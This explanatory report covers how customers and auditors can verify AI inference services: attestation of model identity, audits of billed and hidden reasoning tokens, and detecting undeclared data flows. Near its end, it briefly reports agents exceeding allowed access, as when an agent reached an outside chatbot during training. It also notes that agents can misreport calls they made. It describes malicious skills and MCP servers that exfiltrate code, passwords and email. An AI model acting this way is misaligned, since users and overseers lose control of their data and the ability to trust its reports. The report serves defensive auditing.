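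Apple's Private Cloud Compute protects model files against tampering in the same way as the operating system, and the device specifies a model in each request. But Apple's five stated requirements cover how personal data is handled and whether outsiders can verify this, and none guarantees that a particular model will answer. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers inspect releases, check the log and run the server software on their own Macs, where they use demonstration models.

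*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) is an independent study of the system. The researchers reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and found a way to send their own prompts to the cloud model. Between December 2025 and early March 2026 they ran standard benchmarks, and they repeated some prompts to see whether the model had changed. The answers stayed the same, although Apple had announced a new model in January. Even with one of the most open attested services available, they had to infer which model was running from its behaviour, as an auditor would with any other endpoint.

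They also found that publishing source code isn't enough. Apple's published code checks the signature on a token that authorises requests, but the running servers accepted tokens whose signatures the researchers had overwritten with zeros, so the check seemed to be switched off. Outsiders can't compile the published code and get exactly the program that Apple runs, because Apple doesn't offer reproducible builds. They can inspect the compiled programs that Apple publishes, but this takes much more work than reading source code.

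In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the service would also run in Google's data centres, on Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors. Apple says it will publish all the software for these servers too, and that it keeps a tamper-evident list of every machine. It planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer. The commitments again concern privacy. In a report published by Apple (2026), the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's assertions about its controls over the system that prepares the servers. The report gives customers an outside opinion on Apple's procedures, but they can't use it to check an individual answer.

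Microsoft's confidential inference service on Azure covers the model's identity more directly. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft publishes a policy that customers can verify, which specifies the approved versions of the model, server software and system prompt. But if the policy approves several versions, a successful check shows only that one of them is running.

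Customers of the best-known closed models can't use hardware attestation to check which model ran. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google and Amazon both rent out confidential machines but don't offer attested answers through their model services, Vertex AI and Bedrock. It also found no documentation of confidential inference from OpenAI or Anthropic. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* cites an approach that Anthropic has published, but publishing a design doesn't make it available to customers. *Beyond Training* estimates that providers could comply within two or three years if a regulator required attested inference, because the hardware is already in use.

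### Attestable audits

Unlike an unchanged hash, an attestable audit shows a customer what a closed model can do, because it ties an evaluation and the later service to the same weights.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test a model inside a trusted execution environment. The developer and the evaluator each encrypt their files for this environment, so the evaluator never sees the weights and the developer never sees the test questions. The environment runs the test and signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the weights, the test program and the questions. A public log stores the statement.

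When the service starts, another environment fetches the statement, hashes the weights it has received and stops if the result differs from the hash in the statement. Each answer comes with a signature over the weights' hash, the prompt, the answer and the score. A provider therefore couldn't have the evaluator test a strong model and then use its score to sell a weaker one.

The prototype ran a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which couldn't use a GPU. It produced fewer than two tokens a second, at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. That was 2.2 times the cost of a similar processor without an enclave and about 48 times the cost of an ordinary GPU. (The 21.7 times in the paper's introduction compares the GPU with the ordinary processor, not with the enclave.)

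GPUs with a confidential mode should avoid most of this overhead. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes using them to test closed-weight models for properties such as resistance to malicious instructions hidden in a prompt. An open-source server then runs the model for users and includes the weights' hash in its attestation. A certificate links that hash to the test score.

Schnabl and colleagues also let a developer quantise its model inside an environment that certifies that the small copy came from the original. They suggest that the developer could then evaluate the copy and serve the full model. But in their experiment the 4-bit copy scored 51.4 percent on a general-knowledge test and the full-precision model scored 58.9 percent, although the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in. A customer is safer if the evaluated weights and the served weights have the same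 hash.

The signed statement should also cover the system prompt and the sampling settings.

### Trusting the chip maker

A customer who relies on attestation trusts the chip maker to keep its signing keys safe and to have written its firmware correctly. *FlashProve-Next* adds that she must also trust that the chip doesn't leak secrets through side channels, such as the time an operation takes. It also notes that this kind of attestation doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. A provider that serves one model on several kinds of chip may therefore be able to attest only some of its answers.

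Sometimes the chip maker isn't independent of the provider. In the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, Amazon both supplied the enclave technology and ran the servers. The researchers suggest repeating an audit on several makers' hardware, so that each customer can choose which attestation to trust. However, a flaw in any one of those systems could expose the weights or the test questions.

Makers can often repair faulty firmware, and because attestations cover the firmware, customers can refuse machines without the repair. Physical attacks are harder to counter. Schnabl and colleagues expected memory encryption to protect against an attacker with access to the hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, is more cautious, describing these environments as designed to resist software attacks. In 2025, several research groups showed that people with physical access to a server could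 undermine attestation on major platforms. Intel and AMD responded that their products were not designed to prevent such attacks.

The makers' position may be acceptable to a hospital that rents a confidential machine from a large cloud company and doesn't expect the company's staff to tamper with the memory. It is much less reassuring to an auditor who suspects the provider, because many providers have physical access to their servers. A provider that extracted a signing key could forge an attestation for any model. The evidence is stronger if the provider rents its machines from an independent cloud company, since it would then need that company's help to tamper with them.

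Apple planned for physical attacks. It photographs the components of each server at high resolution, seals the server with a tamper switch and has an outside observer monitor later checks. It also prevents the network from steering a particular customer's requests to one server, so an attacker who compromised a server couldn't choose whose requests to receive. On Google's servers, Apple requires attestations from at least two independent makers for components that could leak customers' data. These measures make an attack by an outsider or a dishonest employee much harder. They offer less protection against Apple itself, which approves the server software and writes the software on customers' devices that checks the attestation.

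### Requests that go elsewhere first

An attestation describes one machine, but a request usually passes through others. Many services decrypt requests at a gateway, which then decides where to send them. The gateway could copy every prompt to another company and still pass the original to the attested machine. The customer would receive an answer from the declared model, with a correct hash and a valid signature. Xiaomi, for instance, allegedly replayed customers' sessions to Claude. If it had recorded those sessions at a gateway, attesting its model wouldn't have revealed the replaying.

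The customer can prevent this kind of copying by encrypting her request with the attested machine's key, as Apple's devices do, so that the gateway can't read it. She loses this protection if she buys through a reseller that needs to read her prompts. Her software also has to check the attestation on every connection, because otherwise a provider could send the checked connections to the attested machine and the rest to a cheaper model.

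The attested machine may also contact other services. A customer could rule this out only if someone had read its software and confirmed that it makes no outbound calls, and a system that searches the web or uses tools probably makes some. Apple's security guide lists a method of retrieving data from servers outside the protected system without revealing which records were requested, according to a copy of its contents list held by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents. Most services don't hide their requests like this, so a customer who wants to know where her data went also needs records of the machine's network traffic.

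## Was the declared amount of computing done?

A provider can run the declared model and still do less work than the customer asked for, or charge for work it didn't do. A hash of the weights reveals neither, so an auditor has to check the amount of computing separately.

### What the bill declares

A provider usually reports how many tokens the model read and how many it wrote. It may charge less for input it has recently processed and cached, and it normally bills hidden reasoning as output. Some providers also let customers choose a reasoning effort, such as low or high, or pay extra for a faster tier. Customers have to rely on what the provider tells them for most of this.

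Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, calculate what a request should cost as

cost = (input − cached) · input price + cached · cache price + output · output price.

Suppose input costs $2 per million tokens, cached input $0.20 and output $10. A request has 10,000 input tokens, 8,000 of them cached. The model writes 4,500 tokens of hidden reasoning and an answer of 500 tokens. The input costs $0.0056 and the output $0.05, of which $0.045 is for reasoning. The customer can count the tokens in her prompt and in the answer, but she can't check the number of reasoning tokens, which account for about 81 percent of the bill.

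Even the visible part is worth checking. Lin and colleagues counted tokens themselves at ten resellers and compared the results with the reported usage and published prices. Some charges deviated from those prices. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites audits of resellers that found deviations of up to 62.8 percent.

### One text, several token counts

A customer can't always tell from the visible text how many tokens a model wrote, because a model can build the same text from different tokens. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, give the example of "Damascus", which a model might write as "Dam" and "ascus". A provider could claim that the model wrote "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge for four tokens instead of two. A customer who runs the official tokeniser on the text gets the standard split, but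 models sometimes write a different one, so a small excess on the bill doesn't prove dishonesty.

Charging per token rewards this kind of over-reporting, and competition can increase the reward. A provider that advertises half its rival's price per token and reports twice as many tokens earns the same from each answer, but looks cheaper and attracts more customers.

One remedy would be to make providers publish the probabilities from which the software drew each token. Many services use top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a limit p. A false split will often contain a token outside that set, which the software could not have drawn. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest split that passes this check is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. But a dishonest provider doesn't need the longest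 one. With a small Llama model at a temperature of 1.3, a simple algorithm found passing splits that would let a provider overcharge customers by up to 11.2 percent when p was 0.99. The overcharge fell to 1.8 percent at 0.95 and 0.28 percent at 0.90.

They recommend charging per character instead. They prove that if a text's price is the sum of its tokens' prices, only a price based on characters removes the incentive to misreport how the text was split into tokens. A provider that charges $10 per million tokens and averages four characters per token could charge $2.50 per million characters and keep its average profit margin, though it would earn less on texts that need more tokens per character. This wouldn't help with hidden reasoning, because the customer can't count hidden characters either.

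### A running test of reported tokens

Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, describe a way to catch a provider that reports false splits. The auditor needs the tokens the provider reported for each answer and the model's next-token probabilities. For each answer, she estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write that exact text, and subtracts this from the reported number to get the excess Eᵢ. She keeps a running score that starts at M₀ = 1:

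Mᵢ = Mᵢ₋₁ · (1 + λ · Eᵢ)

The constant λ controls how strongly each answer affects the score. If the provider is honest, the excess averages zero, so the score has no tendency to rise. An auditor who accuses a provider only when the score passes 20 therefore has a false positive rate of at most 5 percent, however long she continues the audit.

With Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers set λ to 0.07. If a provider adds two tokens to every answer, the score grows by about 14 percent with each answer and passes 20 after about 23 answers. If it adds one token, the score passes 20 after about 45 answers. Random variation makes the real number larger or smaller. In the experiments, the test caught dishonest providers within about 70 answers, and none of the 450 audits of honest providers produced a false alarm.

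All these providers were simulations running small open models. For a closed model, the developer would have to give a trusted auditor access to the probabilities. But if customers saved the tokens a provider reported, the auditor can check those old records and may catch the provider even if it stopped cheating when it heard of the audit.

### Counting reasoning that nobody shows

Developers hide reasoning partly because competitors could train models on it, as the allegations against Moonshot illustrate. It can also reveal private information or help attackers get past safeguards. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *CoIn* that reasoning often takes more than ten times as many tokens as the answer. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes a test of OpenAI's o3 that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. Hidden reasoning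 accounted for more than 60 percent of the cost, so misreporting it by 30 percent could have changed the bill by over $12,000.

CoIn lets a third party audit the token count without reading all the reasoning. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens. It uses an embedding model chosen by the auditor to turn each token and each block into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then hashes each token's list and repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. Giving this last hash to the auditor commits the provider to the whole set.

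The auditor then picks some tokens at random and asks the provider for each token's list of numbers and the hashes that connect it to the final hash. For 1,024 tokens, each check needs only ten of these hashes. If the provider claimed 1,024 tokens but committed to 600, it couldn't supply valid data for the other 424.

A provider could get around this by padding the reasoning with filler. CoIn therefore uses two small neural networks to check whether sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. The auditor starts with 30 percent of the blocks and checks more if the results look suspicious. If the reasoning still fails after she has checked every block, the customer can ask the provider to reveal the reasoning to justify the charge.

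CoIn detected padding 94.7 percent of the time when it was three times as long as the genuine reasoning, but only 40.1 percent of the time when it was 10 percent as long. Honest providers can also fail the audit, because real reasoning contains dead ends that have little to do with the final answer. When tested separately, the two networks wrongly rejected about 12 percent and 17 percent of genuine samples. The full audit gives an honest provider further chances to pass, but each one exposes more of its reasoning. In the experiments, the provider had to disclose less than 40 percent of the block embeddings and less than 4 percent of the tokens. An auditor could use these to reconstruct much of the reasoning's meaning but little of its wording.

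*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* presents PALACE, a system that predicts the length of the reasoning from the prompt and the answer. The auditor compares this prediction with the bill. The provider supplies data for training the predictor but doesn't have to disclose anything about the individual request. Because the same prompt can lead to the same answer through a short or a long chain of reasoning, the auditor has to tolerate large differences between the prediction and the bill.

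In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested CoIn, PALACE and the running test, and found that a provider could pass all three while over-reporting tokens, because each relies on evidence the provider controls. They recommend counting tokens inside a trusted execution environment, which would sign a receipt for each request. This would establish the count for visible text. For hidden reasoning, the environment would also have to show that the declared model generated the tokens, either by running the model or by checking a proof of the computation.

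### Answers made longer on purpose

A provider can also report every token correctly but make the model write more than necessary. In experiments by Chen and colleagues with four open models, five ways of doing this each made answers at least ten times as long on average, while accuracy fell by only 1.88 percentage points. The simplest was a hidden instruction to explain at greater length.

Researchers disagree about whether this is dishonest. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) counts a hidden instruction to think in as many steps as possible as token inflation, even if the customer can read all the reasoning. Hoque and colleagues treat excessive reasoning as inefficiency when the provider really did the work. The customer's objection is strongest when the provider added the instruction secretly, since she might have refused to pay for longer answers.

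The audit by Chen and colleagues relies on the fact that a model already told to write at length doesn't write much more when told again. The auditor sends each of 20 questions twice, once unchanged and once with a request for a longer answer. If the answer grows by more than 60 percent, say from 100 tokens to 250, the question scores 0. Smaller growth, say from 1,000 tokens to 1,200, scores 1, and no growth scores 2. The auditor adds up the three highest scores and flags the service if the total is at least 3.

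The researchers varied the share of requests the provider lengthened, from zero to 100 percent. The test raised an alarm 85.1 percent of the time, averaged over that range. The average false positive rate stayed below 2 percent, but reached 7.3 percent for one model when they added the harmless system prompt "You are a helpful assistant."

They then tested 15 commercial services and flagged seven. All seven were among the ten advertising GPT-5 models, and none of the four selling GPT-4o-mini was flagged. This pattern suggests an innocent explanation: GPT-5 models may respond less to requests for length than the open models used to set the thresholds. Running the same audit on OpenAI's own endpoint would help settle this. The test also assumes that customers can see every token they pay for, which often isn't true of reasoning models. Chen and colleagues say the results don't prove that any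 provider deliberately inflated its answers.

### Receipts for an agent's calls

Coding agents make bills harder to check because one instruction can trigger many calls to a model. If a customer authorises two calls, a reseller could bill one of them twice and leave out the other, and every receipt it showed her would still be genuine.

Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, built a prototype called TokenProv to prevent this. The customer signs a policy that limits the models, the number of calls and the total cost. When a call passes between the harness and the reseller, or between the reseller and the model's provider, both parties sign a record of it. The auditor checks that every call the provider accepted has exactly one receipt. If the reseller leaves a call out of the bill, the provider can send its own copy of the record straight to the auditor.

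TokenProv added 54 to 66 milliseconds per request and had little effect on throughput. The auditor rejected all 1,600 attempted attacks that used valid signatures. But the speed measurements cover only signed receipts, and a provider can sign a false count. To show that the count is right, the provider also needs attested hardware or a computed proof, which TokenProv lets it postpone until somebody requests an audit. The harness, reseller and provider would all have to adopt the system.

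### How fast can the declared model write?

A customer can do one rough check with a clock. To write a token, an ordinary model has to use all its weights, and the processors have to read them from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, takes up 140 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 GPU can read 3.35 terabytes a second, so eight of them can read 26.8 terabytes a second. This gives

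26,800 GB per second ÷ 140 GB per token ≈ 191 tokens per second.

If the model generates one token at a time, this is the maximum speed for a single request. Real speeds are lower because the GPUs also have to exchange results and read stored data about the conversation. The server's total speed across all requests can exceed this limit, because it can read the weights once and use them to generate a token for each of many customers.

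The customer should ask for a long answer to a new question, so that the provider can't return a saved one. The customer then measures the time from sending the request to receiving the last token. If 2,000 tokens arrive within five seconds, the model generated at least 400 tokens a second. This is more than twice the limit for the set-up above, but there are several possible explanations.

| Set-up for the 70-billion-parameter model | Highest speed per request |
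|---|---|
| 16-bit weights, eight H100s | 191 tokens per second |
| 8-bit weights, same GPUs | 383 |
| 4-bit weights, same GPUs | About 766 |
| 16-bit weights, eight newer GPUs reading 8 terabytes a second each | 457 |
| 16-bit weights, eight H100s, three tokens per reading of the weights | 574 |

The last row describes speculative decoding. A small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, so the server reads the large model's weights once for several tokens. With the right rule for accepting guesses, the answers follow the same distribution as if the large model had generated every token, so this isn't substitution. Some specialised chips keep the weights in much faster on-chip memory. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, so the calculation should count only those weights.

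A surprisingly fast endpoint is therefore a reason to ask the provider about its hardware and precision. If the provider says it uses 16-bit weights on eight H100s without speculative decoding, a speed of 400 tokens a second contradicts its answer. A slow endpoint proves nothing, because servers slow down when busy and a provider can delay a faster model's answers. Lin and colleagues treat response times only as a sign of possible substitution.

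Response time also limits how much hidden reasoning a provider can plausibly charge for. If a complete response from the eight-H100 set-up arrives within 20 seconds, the model can have written at most about 3,800 tokens one at a time, so a bill for 12,000 needs an explanation, such as several lines of reasoning run in parallel. For a closed model, the customer usually doesn't know the model's size or hardware, but she can compare the implied reasoning speed with the speed at which the visible answer arrives. A dishonest provider could delay its answers to make a false count look plausible, but its service would then seem slower.

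### The same model with less effort

A provider can also save money by making the declared model reason less. The provider might treat a request for high effort as medium, or stop the reasoning sooner when its servers are busy. If the customer chose high effort, this breaks the provider's declaration about the amount of computing, but it isn't substitution as defined here because the model, version and precision are all as declared.

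If a provider cuts a model's reasoning and reports the lower token count, customers who pay per token pay less. A provider that charges a flat subscription keeps the savings. A provider that cuts the reasoning but reports the old count is also over-reporting tokens.

Tests designed to identify the model may miss reduced reasoning effort, since the weights haven't changed. The composite test by Lu and colleagues could accept it by design if the list of permitted configurations includes the lower reasoning mode. An equality test might detect that the answers differ but wouldn't show why. Tests that calculate the probability of each visible token are also harder to apply, because those probabilities depend on the hidden reasoning that came before.

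Reduced reasoning is easier to detect with difficult problems. In the shadow API study, the researchers suspected that it caused the large drop in Gemini-2.5-flash's medical accuracy. If so, about 15 questions to each endpoint would usually have been enough to notice it. An 80 percent chance of detecting a smaller drop, from 80 to 70 percent, would require about 290 answers from each endpoint.

An auditor can send the same hard problems at every effort setting and record the accuracy, reported reasoning tokens and time taken. If high and medium effort give similar results on problems where they used to differ, the provider may be treating the two settings alike. The auditor needs an earlier record or a trusted endpoint for comparison, because many models set their own reasoning length, and a new version may need fewer tokens to reach the same answer.

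### Checking a whole data centre

Inspectors with access to a data centre could compare the work a provider claims to have done with what its machines could do. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion arithmetic operations per token. A thousand H100s can perform at most about a billion billion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so they can process about 7 million tokens a second. A provider that billed for more than that would have to explain how. But real workloads use well under the maximum, so moderate over-reporting would go unnoticed. Researchers have also proposed measuring power use and network traffic, having chips keep signed records of their work, and re-running random samples of that work. Most of these proposals are meant to verify agreements about training large models rather than customers' bills. Power meters, network monitors and chip attestation already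 exist, but the complete systems are mostly designs and small prototypes. Even a working system would check only the total amount of computing, so a customer would still need a receipt or proof for her own request.

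## Does the system send data to services it has not declared?

A provider can run the declared model and still send a copy of every prompt to another company. Tests of the answers can't reveal this, because copying a prompt doesn't change the answer. To detect it, someone has to monitor the traffic leaving the system, and who can do that depends on where the traffic leaves from.

### Three places where data can leave

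Some calls leave from the customer's own machine. A coding harness on a programmer's laptop has to contact the model's endpoint and may also contact a search engine, a package registry and an error-reporting service. Any add-ons the programmer has installed can also make calls. She controls the machine, so she can log all these calls.

Other calls leave from the servers of the company that sells the application. If that company runs the harness in its own cloud, the customer's log shows traffic only as far as the company's servers. Only the company's records show where those servers then send data, and the customer may be able to secure access to them by contract.

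The remaining calls leave from the model host's backend, where Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded requests to Claude. Customers normally can't see this traffic, and those who bought the model through an application or a reseller may not have a contract with the host.

A customer can learn a good deal about where a chatbot sends her data by recording the traffic on her own machine. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, recorded a browser's traffic while asking 20 popular chatbots the same question, "pregnancy test near me". They then searched the traffic for this phrase and for the test account's name and email address, including encoded, compressed and hashed versions. Seventeen of the chatbots shared data with at least one outside company. In most cases, the shared data included an identifier or web address for the conversation, but not its text.

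Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent readable parts of the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a service that records what users see on a page. All three companies list some recipients of data in their privacy policies, but none lists Clarity. The researchers ran only one ordinary session with each chatbot, so they could have missed occasional calls. Seven of the chatbots offered a private mode, in which the researchers found no conversation text or personal details going to outside companies.

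This method can't detect data that a provider's own servers forward. In the study, Microsoft's Copilot sent its Clarity data to a Copilot address, and ChatGPT sent data with fields related to two analytics companies, Datadog and Statsig, to chatgpt.com. Browser traffic doesn't show whether OpenAI's servers passed any of ChatGPT's data on. A provider could therefore hide a recipient by collecting the data at its own address and forwarding it from there.

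### Controls on the customer's own machine

The customer should start by listing the destinations the system is supposed to contact. For each one, she records which program needs it, why, and what data it should receive. The list also has to include destinations used for the harness's side tasks, such as generating titles.

Documentation is a useful starting point, but it is rarely complete. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examined skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that teach an agent a new task. In its test, Claude Sonnet 5 followed 39 skills and issued 144 commands. Fifty of these, spread over 14 skills, were of a kind that didn't appear in the skill's document. Some of them may never have used the network, but a customer who relied on the documents alone would probably have an incomplete list of the external services. She can fill the gaps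 by running typical tasks in a test environment and recording what the system contacts.

The next step is to set default-deny outbound rules, which block every connection to a destination that isn't in the inventory. An undeclared call then fails and appears in the log. These rules are hard to apply to an agent that searches the web, because it may legitimately need to reach any site. The customer can run the browsing in a separate environment that has no access to her files or passwords. Blocking is difficult even for an AI developer. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that one of its agents had reached an outside chatbot during training.

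The permitted traffic should pass through a logging proxy, a program that relays each connection and records its time, destination and amount of data. If the customer installs the proxy's certificate on her machine, the proxy can also decrypt the traffic and record its contents, although some programs will not connect this way. The log then contains everything the agent sends, including source code and passwords. For this reason, *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026) argues against collecting such material centrally and proposes comparing the records on the developer's own machine.

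Computers connect to numerical addresses, so a program normally looks up the number for a name such as "api.example.com" first, and name-lookup records show which name it requested. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), the Windows monitoring tool Sysmon can record each lookup and the program that made it, as well as program launches and network connections. *Detecting Shadow AI* recommends but doesn't test a rule that uses these records to flag any program that looks up an AI service and then opens a command shell. This monitoring misses agents that run inside a virtual machine or container, unless the customer monitors those too. A program can also skip the lookup by connecting directly to a number, or hide it by sending an encrypted lookup to an outside server. Default-deny rules can block both.

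Finally, the customer needs traces, which are the harness's records of each model call and tool call. These are easiest to link to network traffic if the harness puts an identifier in every request and the proxy logs it. Without an identifier, the customer has to match calls to traffic by program and time. *ANT* (2026), a collection of recorded agent traffic, shows bursts of traffic near the start of each step an agent takes, so matching by time can work, though it is harder when an agent does several things at once. *Tracing the Messy Middle* notes that common tracing formats don't carry a session identity from one tool to another by default, so a developer who uses both Claude Code and Cursor gets two unconnected sets of records.

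### Comparing declared calls with observed traffic

Suppose the programmer asks her coding tool to fix a failing test. The table compares the calls in the harness's trace with the traffic in the proxy's log. The figures and addresses are invented.

| Time | Call in the trace | Destination in the proxy log | Data sent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:02 | Model request | model-host.example | 48 KB | Match |
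| 10:00:09 | Web search | search.example | 2 KB | Match |
| 10:00:14 | Package installation | packages.example | 1 KB | Match |
| 10:00:16 | None | metrics.example | 310 KB | Unexplained |
| 10:00:20 | Test run | None | None | Local command, so no traffic expected |
| 10:00:27 | Model request | model-host.example | 51 KB | Match |

The unexplained upload started two seconds after the agent installed a package, so the package is a likely cause. The customer can check the machine's connection records to see which program sent the data. If it was the package's installation script, neither the harness nor the model's provider is to blame. If it was the harness, the cause may be an error-reporting feature that she overlooked in the settings.

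The 310-kilobyte upload is worrying because it is more than six times as large as the first model request and could hold a compressed copy of a small project. If the proxy decrypted the traffic, the customer can read what the program sent. Otherwise she can block the address and repeat the task to see which parts of it, if any, depend on the call.

The auditor should also look for calls in the trace that have no matching network traffic. The harness may have reused a saved result, or the agent may have reported a call it never made. An agent's statements can't establish what happened. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), which tests skills for hidden malicious instructions, keeps such statements separate from network and system records. For example, an agent's report that it refused or skipped a harmful command doesn't establish that the harmful behaviour occurred.

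A match shows only that the traffic went to an expected destination. If the model requests in the table had been 5 megabytes each, the harness might have been collecting far more files than the task required, even though every destination was in the inventory.

### Why the real recipient can stay hidden

Encryption hides the contents of a connection, but an observer without the keys can usually still see the server's name and numerical address, the timing and the amount of data. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a benchmark in which models were identified from encrypted traffic with 97.7 percent balanced accuracy, which is the average accuracy across the models. A customer might therefore recognise a connection to a language model even if the server's name suggests something else. But identifying a model among known candidates is easier than recognising one in the mixed traffic of a busy company.

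Many companies rent servers and storage from the same few cloud providers, and thousands of them can share one IP address. If the inventory permits an entire cloud provider, a malicious add-on can send data to its author's own account with that provider without breaking any rule. The inventory should therefore list full server names and, if the proxy decrypts traffic, the particular account or storage folder.

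A permitted server can also redirect an agent to another server or contact one itself. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) surveyed advertising on servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents call outside tools. They found 6,499 advertising links, of which 64.9 percent concealed their final destination. The largest group, 41.0 percent of all links, pointed to a redirect on the tool operator's own server. If an agent follows such a link, the customer's proxy will record the next address the agent contacts. But if the operator's server contacts another company itself, the proxy will record only the agent's connection to the operator.

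### Logs that nobody can secretly rewrite

Anyone who can edit a log can remove an embarrassing entry from it. In a tamper-evident log, each entry carries a hash of the one before, so a change to an old entry affects everything that follows:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

H is a hash function, like the one a provider can use to commit to a model's weights. If someone changes the upload in the table from 310 kilobytes to 3, the hash of that entry changes, and so does every later hash. Anyone who saved the latest hash before the change can recalculate the chain and see that the final hash no longer matches the saved one.

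The person who keeps the log must not be able to change the saved hash. Otherwise, that person could change an entry and recalculate the whole chain. A customer who logs her own agent should store the log on a machine that the agent can't write to. When an application vendor keeps the log, the vendor can send the latest hash to the customer or an auditor every few minutes. The hash doesn't reveal the entries, so sharing it doesn't disclose other customers' data. In a dispute months later, the vendor has to produce a log that matches the hashes it has already sent.

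A hash chain protects only the entries in a log, so a vendor that never logs its calls to another company will still have a valid chain. It is therefore better for someone else to record the traffic, such as the cloud company whose network the vendor uses or an auditor with equipment at the edge of that network. The auditor can then check whether every connection in that record also appears in the vendor's log.

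In a security test in February 2026, the company Mitiga Labs published a skill that it described as a testing tool and used coordinated interactions to inflate the skill's download count and reputation. Once a developer had installed and activated the skill, it sent the entire codebase to an outside server. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al., 2026) reports that this took four interactions with the user and left the audit log empty. The paper notes that the agent had only done what the skill asked, so nothing in its actions looked abnormal. To detect such a theft, a customer needs a declaration of which files the skill should read and which addresses it should contact.

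### Tools that sent data without saying so

The best-known real case is postmark-mcp, an MCP server that let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. Its author copied Postmark's code and published it under the same name on npm, a public library of software packages. Security Boulevard's *Malicious MCP Server Found Quietly Stealing Emails* (2025) reports that the first 15 versions worked as promised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the author.

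The package's developer uploaded it on 15 September 2025, and it had 1,643 downloads in total, according to The Hacker News' *first malicious mcp server found* (2025). The malicious update followed on 17 September, as The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* reports, and the security company Koi Security published its findings on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. By then, the copying had gone on for about a week. In ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*, Koi's co-founder warned of assistants that copy emails for months, which describes the general danger better than this case. The number of people affected is unclear, because a download doesn't mean anyone used the package.

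Outbound controls can miss a leak like this one, because the server sent its mail through Postmark and the blind copies presumably left from Postmark's computers. A customer's network log would have shown an ordinary connection to Postmark, which was in her inventory. To find the copies, she would have needed a proxy that read each message and detected the extra address, or Postmark's own delivery records. Checking the package's first version wouldn't have helped either, so customers should pin the version they have reviewed and review every update before installing it.

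In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later measured how often tools do things they don't disclose. They collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python and used an AI model to compare each tool's description with its code. They asked the model once whether the two were consistent and once whether they were inconsistent, then asked a third question if the answers disagreed. Of the 17,030 tools that had a description, 1,907 (11.2 percent) didn't match it. These tools came from 35 percent of the servers.

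Most of the mismatches didn't involve sending data. The most common problem was that a tool did less than its description said. Undeclared side effects accounted for 24.8 percent of the mismatches, or about 470 tools, but this category also includes changing files and using excessive computing power. Shi and colleagues don't report a separate rate for sending data. They also counted each tool only under its main problem, so some tools that sent data may be in another category. For example, one tool that fits two categories was described as converting a "local PDF file" to text, but its code uploaded the file to an outside service.

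The researchers checked 400 of the results by hand. Eight of the 200 tools that the system had flagged were consistent, and five of the 200 that it had passed were not. Because the system passed about 15,000 tools, a 2.5 percent error rate among them would mean that it missed nearly 400 and that the true share of mismatched tools was about 13 percent. The study read the code without running it, so it shows what the tools could do but not how often customers' data left their machines.

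In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two public registries and searched them for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container for up to 60 seconds, recorded its network traffic and system calls, and planted fake passwords and keys for it to find. Of these candidates, 762 behaved suspiciously. Two researchers reviewed the 762 and confirmed that 157 were malicious, or 0.16 percent of all the skills collected. The registries removed all 157.

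Of the 157 skills, 115 did things that a user couldn't have guessed from the documentation, most commonly contacting undocumented addresses. One skill, presented as a workflow tool, collected passwords and sent them to an address disguised as an analytics service. Another sent the attacker a blind copy of every email, as postmark-mcp had. A single actor was responsible for more than half of the malicious skills, so the total is a poor guide to how many people are writing them.

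The rate of 0.16 percent is a minimum. Liu and colleagues reviewed a tenth of the candidates they hadn't confirmed, and 93.2 percent of these contained triggers that hadn't gone off within 60 seconds. Another 1.9 percent were attacks that the test had missed because they needed several sessions. If 1.9 percent of all the unconfirmed candidates were such attacks, the test missed about 80 more malicious skills. The researchers also never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no suspicious pattern. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) describes this as a general limitation of earlier studies, which ran only the agent skills that a previous check had selected.

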